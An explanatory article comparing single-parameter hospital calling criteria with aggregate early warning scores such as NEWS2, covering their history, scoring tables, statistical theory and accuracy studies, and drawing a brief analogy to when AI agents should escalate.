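# Single-parameter calling criteria and aggregate early warning scores: which kind of trigger works better, and what this means for AI agents

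## Two ways hospitals decide when to call for help

An early warning system is a rule that staff on an ordinary hospital ward use to decide when a patient has become ill enough to need expert help. Hospitals use two main kinds. Single-parameter criteria, also called calling criteria, set one or two limits for each vital sign, and staff call an emergency team for any patient whose vital signs cross any limit. An aggregate weighted score gives each vital sign points based on how far it is from normal, and staff call for help when the points reach a set total. Calling criteria are popular in Australia and the United States, and aggregate scores in the United Kingdom.

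The two rules pick out different patients, so it matters which one a hospital uses. Designers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation) face a similar choice about whether an agent should stop and ask because of one serious risk or because of several moderate risks combined.

### Why wards need a trigger

Cardiac arrest in hospital is usually fatal. Parr, Hadfield and colleagues (2001) cite a one-year survival rate of 15% in *The Medical Emergency Team*. But an arrest on a ward often follows hours of visible decline. In 1990 Schein and colleagues studied 64 patients and found that breathing or mental function had frequently worsened before the arrest. Many of the warning signs were routine measurements, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, that nurses were already recording.

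Ward staff therefore had the information, but no fixed threshold at which someone had to act on it. Traditionally, a nurse who was worried about a patient would call the junior doctor on that patient's team, and critical care specialists became involved only if the doctor passed the problem on.

A rapid response system is a hospital's standing arrangement to close that gap. Patel and Gillon divide it into four "limbs". The afferent limb covers how staff notice that a patient is getting worse, and the efferent limb covers who responds and what they do. The administrative and governance limbs support the other two. Calling criteria and scores both belong to the afferent limb, and doctors often call them track and trigger systems.

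The choice of trigger tends to go with a style of response. Australian and American hospitals typically send a full team at once and release members who aren't needed. British hospitals more often start with a ward nurse or junior doctor and add expertise as required. This stepped response suits a score, because a score has several levels, while a list of limits gives only a yes or a no. Patel and Gillon note that a full team can start definitive treatment immediately, but it costs more and may intimidate staff into calling late. A stepped response is less daunting to activate and may be cheaper, but the patient can lose time while the first responder realizes more help is needed. They found no high-quality evidence directly comparing the two styles, and it is still disputed whether rapid response systems save lives at all. Triggers are also hard to compare because a hospital that switches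 from one to the other may also change who comes to the bedside.

### Calling criteria, from Liverpool to Between the Flags

The medical emergency team (MET) began at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney. In 1989, according to *Do nurses know when to summon emergency assistance?*, 71% of patients who had a cardiac arrest on the hospital's general wards died. The hospital had a cardiac arrest team, but staff called it only once a patient's heart had stopped. In 1990 the hospital replaced it with the MET, which staff could call earlier. The MET consisted of an intensive care nurse and three registrars (doctors in specialist training) from anaesthetics, general medicine and intensive care. Lee and colleagues described the model in 1995 and analysed 522 calls.

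Parr and colleagues give the hospital's full list of criteria in their study of the calls made in 1998:

| Area | Staff call the team if |
|---|---|
| Airway | the airway is under threat |
| Breathing | breathing stops, or the rate is below 5 or above 36 breaths a minute |
| Circulation | the heart stops, the pulse is below 40 or above 140 beats a minute, or systolic blood pressure is below 90 mmHg |
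| Consciousness | the patient suddenly becomes less conscious, drops more than 2 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, or has repeated or prolonged seizures |
| Other | they are seriously worried about a patient who meets none of the criteria above |

(Systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood pressure readings. The Glasgow Coma Scale grades eye opening, speech and movement, with a top score of 15. The upper breathing limit appears as 36 in the paper's list and 35 in its results.)

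Using the list takes no arithmetic, because staff compare each sign with its own limit and call if any one is past its limit. How far past makes no difference, and neither do the other signs. A pulse of 141 leads to the same call as a pulse of 180, while a pulse of 139 leads to none. In 1998 staff made 713 calls to 559 inpatients. The most common reasons were a fall on the Glasgow Coma Scale (155 calls), low blood pressure (142) and fast breathing (109).

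Other hospitals adopted the idea, sometimes with different limits. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, took 44 different sets of criteria from two earlier publications. Their example limits for pulse are 40 and 120, so a pulse of 130 would trigger a call under that list but not in Liverpool. Some lists also set limits for oxygen saturation (the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen) or temperature, which Liverpool's did not. "Single-parameter criteria" therefore refers to a family of rules, and a result for one list may not hold for another.

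New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, later adopted a standard single-parameter system called Between the Flags. It is named after the flags that mark the patrolled stretch of an Australian beach. A vital sign in the yellow zone of the chart prompts a review by ward staff, and one in the red zone prompts an emergency call. The system therefore has two levels of response but still sets separate limits for each vital sign.

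### The points score and NEWS2

The first points score came from the UK. *An early warning scoring system for detecting developing critical illness* (Morgan, Lloyd-Williams and colleagues, 1997) proposed adding up weighted points for vital signs. British hospitals then wrote their own versions. Patel and Gillon report that by 2010 London hospitals alone were using eleven different track and trigger systems. The versions used different signs and weights, so the same patient could score differently from one hospital to another.

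The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, set out to replace the existing early warning scores with a single National Early Warning Score (NEWS). Its working party started largely from a score built in Portsmouth, adjusted it using clinical judgement, and tested the result on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 patient episodes. The College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012) argues for adding up scores for several vital signs because serious disturbance of one sign alone is uncommon, and the combined disturbance of several is a more robust measure of how ill someone is.

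The working party made an exception for any single sign that scored the maximum of 3 points, which the chart shows in red. This "red score" triggers an urgent review whatever the total. The members felt that staff could not ignore a pulse of 40 or a temperature of 35°C just because everything else looked normal. NEWS is therefore a hybrid that relies mostly on the total score but also has a single-parameter trigger.

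The College revised the score in December 2017. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) contains the current points table, in which the columns to the left of 0 are for values below normal and those to the right are mostly for values above it:

| Vital sign | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
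| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or extra oxygen | | oxygen | | air | | | |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse per minute | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | | | | alert | | | newly confused, or not alert |
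| Temperature (°C) | ≤35.0 | | 35.1 to 36.0 | 36.1 to 38.0 | 38.1 to 39.0 | above 39.0 | |

Staff use only one of the two oxygen scales for a given patient. They read off the points in each row and add them, for a total between 0 and 20. The total then sets who should come, how fast, and how often staff should repeat the measurements:

| Score | Response | Minimum monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine ward care | Every 12 hours |
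| 1–4 | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate | Every 4 to 6 hours |
| Red score (3 on any one sign) | A clinician, usually a ward doctor, reviews the patient urgently | Every hour |
| 5–6 | A ward doctor or acute team nurse reviews the patient urgently and decides whether to call a critical care team | Every hour |
| 7 or more | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment | Continuous |

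NEWS2 kept the thresholds of 5 and 7 and most of the points from the 2012 version. One change was a second scale for oxygen saturation, Scale 2, for patients whose lungs do not clear carbon dioxide properly, most often because of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Too much oxygen can harm these patients, so doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92%. On the old chart, a patient within that range could still score 5, with 3 points for low saturation and 2 for receiving oxygen. Staff might then turn up the oxygen to bring the score down. Scale 2 gives no points for a saturation within the target range and adds points when a patient on oxygen goes above it.

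The other addition to the scoring was new confusion, which adds 3 points in NEWS2. The 2012 chart recorded only whether a patient was alert or responded only to voice, only to pain or not at all, so a patient who was awake but suddenly disoriented could score 0. The College also told staff to consider sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in any patient who had or might have an infection and scored 5 or more.

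The most important revision for comparing the two kinds of rule was to the red score. In 2012, a red score had the same risk level as a total of 5 or 6. The Royal College of Physicians lowered that level from "medium" to "low–medium" in 2017, after new studies found that a red score was a less specific predictor of harm than a total of 5. A red score still prompts an urgent review.

Those rules are still current. The 2017 report carries a review date of 2022, and the Royal College of Physicians dated a later printing of the observation chart December 2022. But in July 2026 its web page, *The National Early Warning Score*, still described the December 2017 edition as the latest version. The recent change in England concerns children, who have a separate score. *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children* (Kirby, 2026) reported in November that NHS England is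 extending that score from inpatient wards to emergency departments from winter 2026.

Both kinds of system let staff call for help even when the measurements alone would not trigger a call. The last criterion on Liverpool's list is worry about the patient, and the Royal College of Physicians states that concern should always override the score if a professional thinks it necessary to escalate. In Liverpool in 1998, worry was the only criterion for 83 calls, or 11.6% of the total. Thirteen of those patients went to intensive care and none died during the call. Staff often gave no reason for their worry. When they did, the most common was a fall in oxygen saturation, for which the list had no limit. Parr and colleagues could not tell whether these patients had benefited from early help or whether staff were overusing the team. Because worry can trigger a call under either system, Smith and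 colleagues compared only the physiological parts.

### Two patients under both rules

Two invented patients show how the rules can disagree. Patient A is breathing air, is fully alert, and has five vital signs that are each somewhat abnormal:

| Vital sign | Patient A | NEWS2 points | Liverpool limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | below 5, above 36 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 | none |
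| Temperature | 38.5°C | 1 | none |
| Systolic pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 | below 90 |
| Pulse | 112 | 2 | below 40, above 140 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | sudden fall |
| **Total** | | **7** | **no limit crossed** |

A total of 7 triggers an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. Under the Liverpool list, nobody comes unless a nurse is worried. Stricter lists might also miss patient A, because a pulse of 112 is below the limit of 120 and a saturation of 94% is above the 90% limit that some lists use. A yellow zone like the one in Between the Flags might prompt a ward review of patient A, depending on its limits. The score also has a sharp cutoff. If patient A's temperature were 38.0°C, the total would be 6 and the response would drop from an emergency assessment to an urgent review.

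Patient B has a pulse of 135 and is otherwise normal. The pulse scores 3 points, and a total of 3 on its own would mean a nurse's assessment. Because all 3 points come from one sign, this is also a red score, so a ward doctor should review patient B urgently. A hospital with an upper pulse limit of 130 would send the full emergency team, while Liverpool, with its limit of 140, would send nobody. For this patient, the response depends at least as much on where a hospital sets its limits as on which kind of rule it uses.

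The score ranks patient A as far more urgent than patient B, while a list with a pulse limit of 130 ranks them in the reverse order. Which ranking is better depends on what usually happens to such patients, which researchers study using large sets of hospital records.

### How studies measure accuracy

Most such studies apply a rule to past observations and check whether a bad outcome followed, usually death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 sets of observations and that a bad outcome followed 20 of them. A rule might divide them like this (the counts are invented):

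| | Bad outcome followed | No bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No alert | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of bad outcomes that the rule flagged beforehand: 10 of 20, or 50%.
- **Specificity** is the share of cases without a bad outcome that the rule left unflagged: 940 of 980, or about 96%.
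- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that a bad outcome followed: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- **Trigger rate** is the share of all observations that set off an alert: 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Researchers use it as a measure of workload.

Four out of five alerts in this example are false alarms, even with a specificity of 96%, because bad outcomes are rare. The 4% of safe cases that trigger an alert outnumber the dangerous cases that do. If only 1% of observations came before a bad outcome instead of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 11%. Positive predictive values from two hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless their patients are about equally ill. Results also depend on whether a study counts sets of observations or whole admissions, because a rule has many chances to trigger an alert during a three-day stay on a ward.

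Changing the threshold changes all of these figures. If staff call at a NEWS of 5 instead of 7, they catch more of the bad outcomes but answer more false alarms. To judge a score across all its thresholds, researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at each one and measure the area under the curve. This area, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with a bad outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients who died had scored 7 and 3, and two who recovered had scored 3 and 1, the patient who died would have the higher score in three of the four possible pairs and tie in the other. The AUROC would be 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875.

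The AUROC is an awkward measure for calling criteria. A list of limits gives only a yes or a no, so it has one sensitivity and one specificity and makes a single point on the plot. Its AUROC is just the average of those two figures, about 0.73 for the invented rule above. A score may have a higher AUROC partly because it has more levels, even if it does no better at the threshold staff use. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the whole curve for NEWS and marking each list as a point on the same plot. A point below the curve means that some NEWS threshold, or a mix of two neighbouring ones, catches as many bad outcomes with fewer false alarms. They also plotted sensitivity against trigger rate, which shows how many alerts staff would have to answer to catch a given share of the bad outcomes.

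## What each rule can and cannot detect, in theory

Both rules start from the same readings. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₖ for a patient's k vital signs, where each x measures how far that sign is from normal, so that a very slow pulse and a very fast one both count as high. A list of limits triggers a call when

xᵢ > tᵢ for at least one sign i,

where tᵢ is the limit for that sign. A score first turns each reading into points, wᵢ(xᵢ), and triggers a call when

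w₁(x₁) + w₂(x₂) + … + wₖ(xₖ) ≥ T,

where T is the set total.

A score can reproduce any list of limits by giving each reading past its limit enough points to reach the trigger threshold alone, and every other reading 0. In practice, the two rules differ in how much a single sign can contribute. In NEWS2, no row of the chart is worth more than 3 points, so a total of 5 takes at least two abnormal rows and a total of 7 takes at least three. Points also stop rising beyond a certain level, so a systolic pressure of 60 earns the same 3 points as a pressure of 90.

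### The rules on a plane

With only two vital signs, every patient is a point on a plane, and each rule marks out a region where staff should call. *Continuous monitoring in COVID-19 care* describes a real score of this kind, which a hospital calculated every five minutes from breathing rate and pulse alone. Totals below 3 counted as normal. The table gives the total for each combination, with elevated totals in bold:

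| Breaths per minute | Pulse below 40 | 40–50 | 51–100 | 101–110 | 111–130 | above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 30 | **5** | **4** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** |
| 21–30 | **4** | **3** | 2 | **3** | **4** | **5** |
| 15–20 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 2 | **3** | **4** |
| 9–14 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| below 9 | **4** | **3** | 2 | **3** | **4** | **5** |

The bold region has a stepped edge. On the same plane, the Liverpool limits form a rectangle, with pulse between 40 and 140 and breathing rate between 5 and 36. Patients inside it don't trigger a call under those limits. A patient with a pulse of 105 and a breathing rate of 24 is inside the rectangle but scores 3, so only the score triggers a call. Only the Liverpool limits trigger a call for a patient with a pulse of 38 and a breathing rate of 12, who is outside the rectangle but scores 2.

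Some of this disagreement comes from where the designers put their cutoffs, as it did for patient B. To remove that effect, we can put both signs on a common scale and give both rules the same false alarm rate. Suppose that in stable patients the two signs vary independently, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that only high values are a bad sign. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the any-one rule needs a limit of 1.95 on each sign, and a plain sum needs a threshold of 2.33. The sum can then catch patients who are moderately abnormal on both signs, such as one at 1.5 on each, who is under both limits but has a sum of 3.0. It can miss patients who are extreme on one sign and unremarkable on the other, such as one at 2.2 and −0.5, whom the any-one rule catches but whose sum is only 1.7.

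### Why adding up evidence makes sense

Adding up scores for separate readings has a basis in probability. Suppose that a bad outcome follows 2% of observation sets, or odds of 2 to 98, and that a moderately fast pulse is three times as common before a bad outcome as otherwise. The pulse reading then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which means it multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the risk from 2% to about 6%.

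If signs such as pulse and breathing rate are independent of each other, both among patients who will deteriorate and among those who won't, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three moderate abnormalities with a ratio of 3 each multiply the odds by 27, and the risk rises to about 36%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 3, each moderate abnormality is worth 1 point, and a single extreme reading that is 27 times as common before a bad outcome as otherwise is worth 3, so three moderate abnormalities and one such extreme reading mean the same risk. When points are log-likelihood ratios, the total therefore ranks patients by risk, and no other rule with the same false alarm rate detects more bad outcomes.

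Engineers use the same result to combine yes-or-no reports from separate sensors. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) gives the weight for a sensor that raises an alarm as

log [(1 − m)(1 − f) / (m × f)],

where m is the sensor's chance of missing a real event and f its chance of a false alarm. A sensor that makes each error 10% of the time gets about 2.6 times the weight of one that makes each error 30% of the time. If all the sensors are equally reliable, the weights are equal and the best rule is to count alarms, as *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) explains. Calling on any one alarm is the version of that rule with the count set at 1, and nothing in the theory makes 1 the right number in general.

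Hospital scores only approximate this ideal. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 scores built with prediction models, and 15 of them used logistic regression, which adds up weighted signs on the log-odds scale. But simple bedside charts typically allow every vital sign up to 3 points. Gerry and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming all the signs are equally predictive, which is unlikely.

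### When the sum goes wrong

That argument relies heavily on independence. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* notes that independence greatly simplifies the calculations when doctors combine several diagnostic tests. But vital signs often change together. A fever tends to speed up the pulse, so a patient with both may earn points twice for what is largely one piece of evidence. Suppose each sign has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, but the two together have a ratio of only 4. Multiplying the separate ratios gives a risk of about 16%, when the true figure is about 8%. Logistic regression can reduce this error because it fits all the weights together, but a chart doesn't correct for it if the designers chose the points for each sign separately.

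Both rules can also miss unusual combinations of correlated signs. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* analyzes factory data on two measurements that normally rise and fall together. In two of the 20 batches, each measurement was within its own limits, but the combination was clearly unusual. A list of limits can't detect that, and neither can a score that rates each sign separately and adds the points. Both kinds of rule also ignore trends unless the designer includes them. A systolic pressure that falls from 180 to 112 in an hour scores 0 points in NEWS2 at both readings and stays within Liverpool's limits.

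In a summed score, normal readings can also outweigh a dangerous one. A true log-likelihood score would subtract points for normal readings, because they are less common before a bad outcome. Five normal readings with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 each would together multiply the odds by 0.33, which almost cancels one moderate abnormality. If the signs are independent, the patient's risk really is that much lower. But if one extreme reading is dangerous whatever the others are, adding the scores understates the risk. NEWS2 never subtracts points for normal readings, and its red score flags a single dangerous sign.

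Missing readings cause a more practical problem. If nobody takes a patient's temperature, it adds nothing to the total, as if it were normal. If a nurse skipped Patient A's breathing rate, the total would fall from 7 to 5, too low to trigger the emergency assessment. With a list of limits, a missing reading prevents an alert only if that sign was the sole one outside its limit.

Readings on wards are not missing at random. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients. Among the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained readings that should have triggered an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones. Scoring a missing reading as normal would therefore be a mistake in the sets where alerts are most often due. But a gap can also suggest that a patient is well, for instance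 if staff order fewer tests for patients who look well. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested an AI-based score that fills a gap with the patient's last reading or, failing that, a normal value. Its AUROC was 0.918 on the records of 6,039 hospital encounters, and fell to 0.885 with one kind of statistical estimate and 0.827 with another. The comparison somewhat favours the original method, because the score normally uses it.

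### Why each extra limit adds false alarms

Suppose that a stable patient has a probability a of crossing any one limit by chance. The patient stays within that limit with probability 1 − a, and within all k limits, if the signs are independent, with probability (1 − a)ᵏ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

| Chance of crossing each limit | 1 sign | 3 signs | 6 signs | 12 signs |
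|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 46.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The 5% row shows what would happen if hospitals used ordinary laboratory normal ranges as calling criteria. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* explains that, by convention, 5% of people without disease fall outside such a range. The 0.27% row uses the standard for factory control charts, which set limits three standard deviations on either side of the average. One chart gives a false signal about once in 370 readings, and six independent charts together give one about once in 62 sets of readings.

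A designer can hold down the overall false alarm rate by widening the limits. With six signs, keeping the overall rate at 5% means each sign can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.85%, which moves its limit from 1.64 to 2.39 standard deviations. The list then cannot detect moderate abnormalities, however many occur together.

The formula overstates the problem when signs are correlated, because false alarms then tend to occur in the same patients. *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025) simulated a statistical version of the any-one rule, with limits set for a 5% false alarm rate. The actual rate was 4.5% when the correlation between signals was 0.3, and 2.7% when it was 0.6. For a sum, correlation raises the false alarm rate. If a threshold for the sum of six standard normal signals gives 5% false alarms when the signals are independent, it gives about 15% when every pair has a correlation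 of 0.3, because chance fluctuations cancel out less.

Adding signs can also increase false alarms in aggregate scores. Points are never negative, so adding a sign without raising the threshold can create alerts but can't remove any. NEWS2 added new confusion as a sign in this way. The increase is smaller than with single-parameter criteria because one chance abnormal reading rarely pushes the total over the threshold.

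*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports a test of single limits on continuous readings from wireless sensors in surgical wards. The limits eventually detected all 15 complications, 13 of them early, but they also produced about two alarms per patient per day, 83.6% of which were false. Continuous measurement contributed to these alarms because it checks readings against each limit far more often than a nurse's rounds do.

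### Many weak signals or a few strong ones

For example, if six independent signals are each standard normal in a stable patient, and both rules are set to a 5% false alarm rate, the any-one rule alerts when any signal is above 2.39. The sum of the six signals has a standard deviation of 2.45 (the square root of 6), so the sum rule alerts when the total is above 4.03.

Suppose a patient deteriorates and one signal rises by 3 on average. That signal still stays under its limit 27% of the time, and the other five all stay under theirs 95.8% of the time. The any-one rule misses the patient only if both happen, about 26% of the time, so it detects about 74% of such patients. The sum now averages 3, below its threshold of 4.03, and detects only about 34%. The sum does better if all six signals rise by 1 on average. Each signal then stays under its limit 91.7% of the time, and all six do so 59.5%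 of the time, so the any-one rule detects about 40%. The sum averages 6 and detects about 79%.

| What changes in the patient | Any-one rule detects | Sum detects |
|---|---|---|
| One signal rises by 3 | 74.2% | 33.7% |
| One signal rises by 2 | 37.7% | 20.4% |
| Two signals rise by 2 | 59.1% | 49.5% |
| Three signals rise by 2 | 73.2% | 78.9% |
| All six signals rise by 1 | 40.5% | 78.9% |

The last two rows have the same figure for the sum because a plain sum depends only on the total rise, which is 6 in both. When signals rise by 2 each, the sum does better than the any-one rule if at least three of the six rise.

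Correlation between signals shrinks the sum's advantage. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.3 and both thresholds are adjusted to restore the 5% false alarm rate, the sum detects about 46% of patients when all six signals rise by 1, against 35% for the any-one rule. When one signal rises by 3, the sum detects about 19% and the any-one rule still detects about 75%. A designer who knows the correlations can do better than a plain sum, but they are hard to build into a paper chart.

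Statisticians have studied this choice for decades as the problem of combining several tests into one verdict. Allan Birnbaum showed in 1954 that any rule that becomes more likely to alert as the individual results become more extreme is the best possible rule against some pattern of trouble. Both hospital rules meet that condition, so neither is wrong in principle. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) start from Birnbaum's result in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*. They show that the plain sum is the most powerful rule when every signal shifts by the same amount, but they find the any-one rule "very difficult to justify in practice" because the pattern for which it is exactly optimal is so artificial.

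A single-parameter rule does better when only one signal shifts and nobody knows in advance which one. The best rule in that case averages the signals' likelihood ratios, not their logarithms. For a shift of 3, a reading of 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 90, while a reading of 1 has a ratio of about 0.2. The largest reading dominates the average, so a rule that uses only the largest reading comes close to the best one.

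The same pattern holds for very large numbers of signals. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares a test that adds up squared signals, so that high and low values both count, with a test that uses only the largest. Its results imply that, with 10,000 signals, the sum is close to optimal if roughly 100 or more have shifted, and the largest value is if roughly 10 or fewer have. Between those numbers, neither test is close to optimal and both can fail completely.

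Higher criticism covers the gap. It compares the number of signals past a cutoff with the number expected by chance, and repeats this for many cutoffs to find the largest excess. The idea came from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students, about a researcher who is proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, proved that for large numbers of signals the method works wherever any test could, without knowing in advance how many signals have shifted or by how much. One can also run both a sum test and a largest-value test and give each half of the false alarm allowance, as in *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025).

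These theorems are only a rough guide to a ward chart. Donoho and Jin ran their main simulation with a million signals and left open how well the theory describes small samples. According to Arias-Castro and colleagues, the sum of squares can detect a single shifted signal among p only if the shift is about as large as the fourth root of p, while the largest-value test can detect a shift of about √(2 log p). For 10,000 signals, those figures are 10 and 4.3. For six signals, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the largest-value test loses its advantage, and the exact calculation in the table is a better guide.

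Which rule detects more therefore depends on how vital signs change as patients deteriorate. Adding points should detect more if serious disturbance of one sign alone is as uncommon as the Royal College of Physicians believed, while separate limits should detect more if many patients have one sign that becomes extreme while the rest stay near normal. Only records of what happened to real patients can settle this.

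## Accuracy studies on adult hospital wards

Most studies of adult ward patients have found that aggregate scores identify more patients who are about to deteriorate than single-parameter criteria do, for about the same number of false alarms. The size of the advantage varies widely, and one large study found none at the cutoffs it compared. Several of the researchers helped to build the scores they tested.

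### NEWS against 44 lists of limits

Smith and colleagues applied the 2012 version of NEWS and 44 lists of calling criteria to the same records from a large hospital in Portsmouth, England. Staff there entered vital signs on handheld devices at the bedside, and the records contained 2,245,778 complete sets of observations from 103,998 admissions between 2011 and 2013. For each set, the researchers checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or made an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Such an event followed 20,705 sets (0.9%).

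The 44 lists ranged in sensitivity from 19.6% to 71.2% and in specificity from 71.5% to 98.5%. All of them fell below the ROC curve for NEWS, both for the combined outcome, where NEWS had an AUROC of 0.88, and for each of the three events separately. Some lists caught more bad outcomes than NEWS did at its emergency threshold of 7, but each of those lists also produced more false alarms.

The size of the gap is easiest to see between rules with the same specificity. Two of the lists match a NEWS threshold almost exactly:

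| Rule | Specificity | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellomo list | 95.3% | 42.4% | 7.7% | 50 |
| NEWS of 6 or more | 95.2% | 56.0% | 9.8% | 53 |
| Bell list (restricted) | 97.4% | 32.7% | 10.5% | 29 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 97.4% | 44.5% | 13.7% | 30 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two and the number of bad outcomes. The Bellomo list, which comes from an early trial of a medical emergency team, has limits of 40 and 130 for pulse, 8 and 30 for breathing rate, and 90 for systolic pressure. It flagged 42.4% of the 20,705 sets that came before a bad outcome, or about 8,800, and 4.7% of the other 2,225,073, or about 104,600, so 7.7% of its roughly 113,400 alerts were correct. The same calculation for a NEWS of 6 or more gives about 11,600 correct alerts out of 118,400, or 9.8%. NEWS therefore flagged about 2,800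 more of the sets that came before a bad outcome, with about 2,200 more false alarms. Under either rule, at least nine alerts in ten were not followed by a bad outcome within a day.

The Liverpool limits, listed in the study under Parr's name, had a sensitivity of 32.5% and a specificity of 96.3%, which is halfway between the specificities of NEWS thresholds 6 and 7. A hospital that tossed a coin to choose between those two thresholds would have had the same false alarm rate as the Liverpool limits and a sensitivity of about 50%.

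Better limits narrow the gap between single-parameter criteria and NEWS but do not close it. Among the lists of criteria with a specificity near 95%, one of the strongest came from an earlier study that tested different limits. That list had a sensitivity of 46.1% at a specificity of 95.4%, while a mix of NEWS thresholds would reach about 55% at the same specificity.

A list can include limits for all six measured vital signs and still perform worse than NEWS. The McGloin list does so, and it had a sensitivity of 63.2% at a specificity of 78.9%. NEWS would have had a sensitivity of about 81% at the same specificity. One of the McGloin limits is a pulse below 60. The average pulse in Portsmouth was about 80, with a standard deviation of 16, so if pulses followed a normal distribution, that limit alone would trigger an alert on roughly one set of readings in ten. A single badly placed limit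 can cause many false alarms because the patient's other readings cannot offset it.

Both kinds of rule are weak at predicting cardiac arrest. An arrest was the first event after 2,231 sets of vital signs, about one in 1,000. At a specificity of about 95%, the Bellomo list flagged 21.5% of those sets and a NEWS of 6 or more flagged 31.5%. About one in 235 Bellomo alerts came before an arrest, compared with about one in 167 NEWS alerts. The AUROC of NEWS was 0.78 for cardiac arrest, compared with 0.86 for intensive care admission and 0.91 for death. Some arrests probably begin with a sudden heart rhythm disturbance, which gives little warning in the vital signs. Patients in obvious decline may also go to intensive care first, or have an order not to attempt resuscitation, and so not be counted among the arrests.

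Several features of this study favour NEWS. The score's direct predecessor was developed at the same hospital, and prediction rules tend to perform best where they were developed. Smith sat on the group that developed NEWS, and another author, Prytherch, helped the Royal College of Physicians test it. The study also used only complete sets of observations, so missing readings could not lower a patient's total score.

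How the study defined reduced consciousness may matter too. When applying the lists, Smith and colleagues counted only patients who responded to pain alone or not at all. NEWS also gives 3 points for responding only to voice, which was recorded in 20,096 of the sets. Smith and colleagues argued that a patient whose Glasgow Coma Scale score had fallen sharply would almost never still respond to voice. But Liverpool's list also includes any sudden fall in consciousness, so a nurse using it might well have called the team for some of those patients.

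None of this is likely to explain a gap of 12 to 14 percentage points by itself. To check that patients with long records were not driving the result, the researchers repeated the analysis on 10,000 random samples with one set of observations per admission, and the rules kept essentially the same positions. The result across 44 lists is less decisive than the number suggests, because many of the lists are nearly identical. For instance, Bell's standard list and Bellomo's have the same sensitivity and specificity to one decimal place.

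### Comparisons in other hospitals

American and Finnish studies generally found aggregate scores more accurate than single-parameter rules. *Risk stratification of hospitalized patients on the wards* (2013) compared several rules on more than 59,000 ward admissions. Single-parameter rules, including the criteria from MERIT, a randomized trial of medical emergency teams, were generally the least accurate. Aggregate scores were generally the most accurate, and the best had AUROCs of 0.78 for a composite outcome and 0.88 for death.

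Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared NEWS with Between the Flags (BTF), the New South Wales system, in a much larger study, *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*. It covered 1,487,263 hospital stays at 22 hospitals in California and six in Illinois. For each stay, they took the highest level each tool reached before any death or move to intensive care, and tested how well it separated patients who died from those who survived. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.87 in California and 0.86 in Illinois, while BTF had 0.73 and 0.74, the lowest of the five tools in the study. NEWS also flagged the fewest patients for any given share of deaths identified. A NEWS threshold of 8 flagged 16% of all patients and 72% to 74% of those who died.

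Liu and colleagues assumed that any vital sign staff had not yet recorded was normal. This should reduce the accuracy of an aggregate score more than that of single-parameter criteria, but NEWS was still more accurate. Its advantage was clearest for predicting death, however. For death or transfer to intensive care among patients without a suspected infection, its AUROC was only 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

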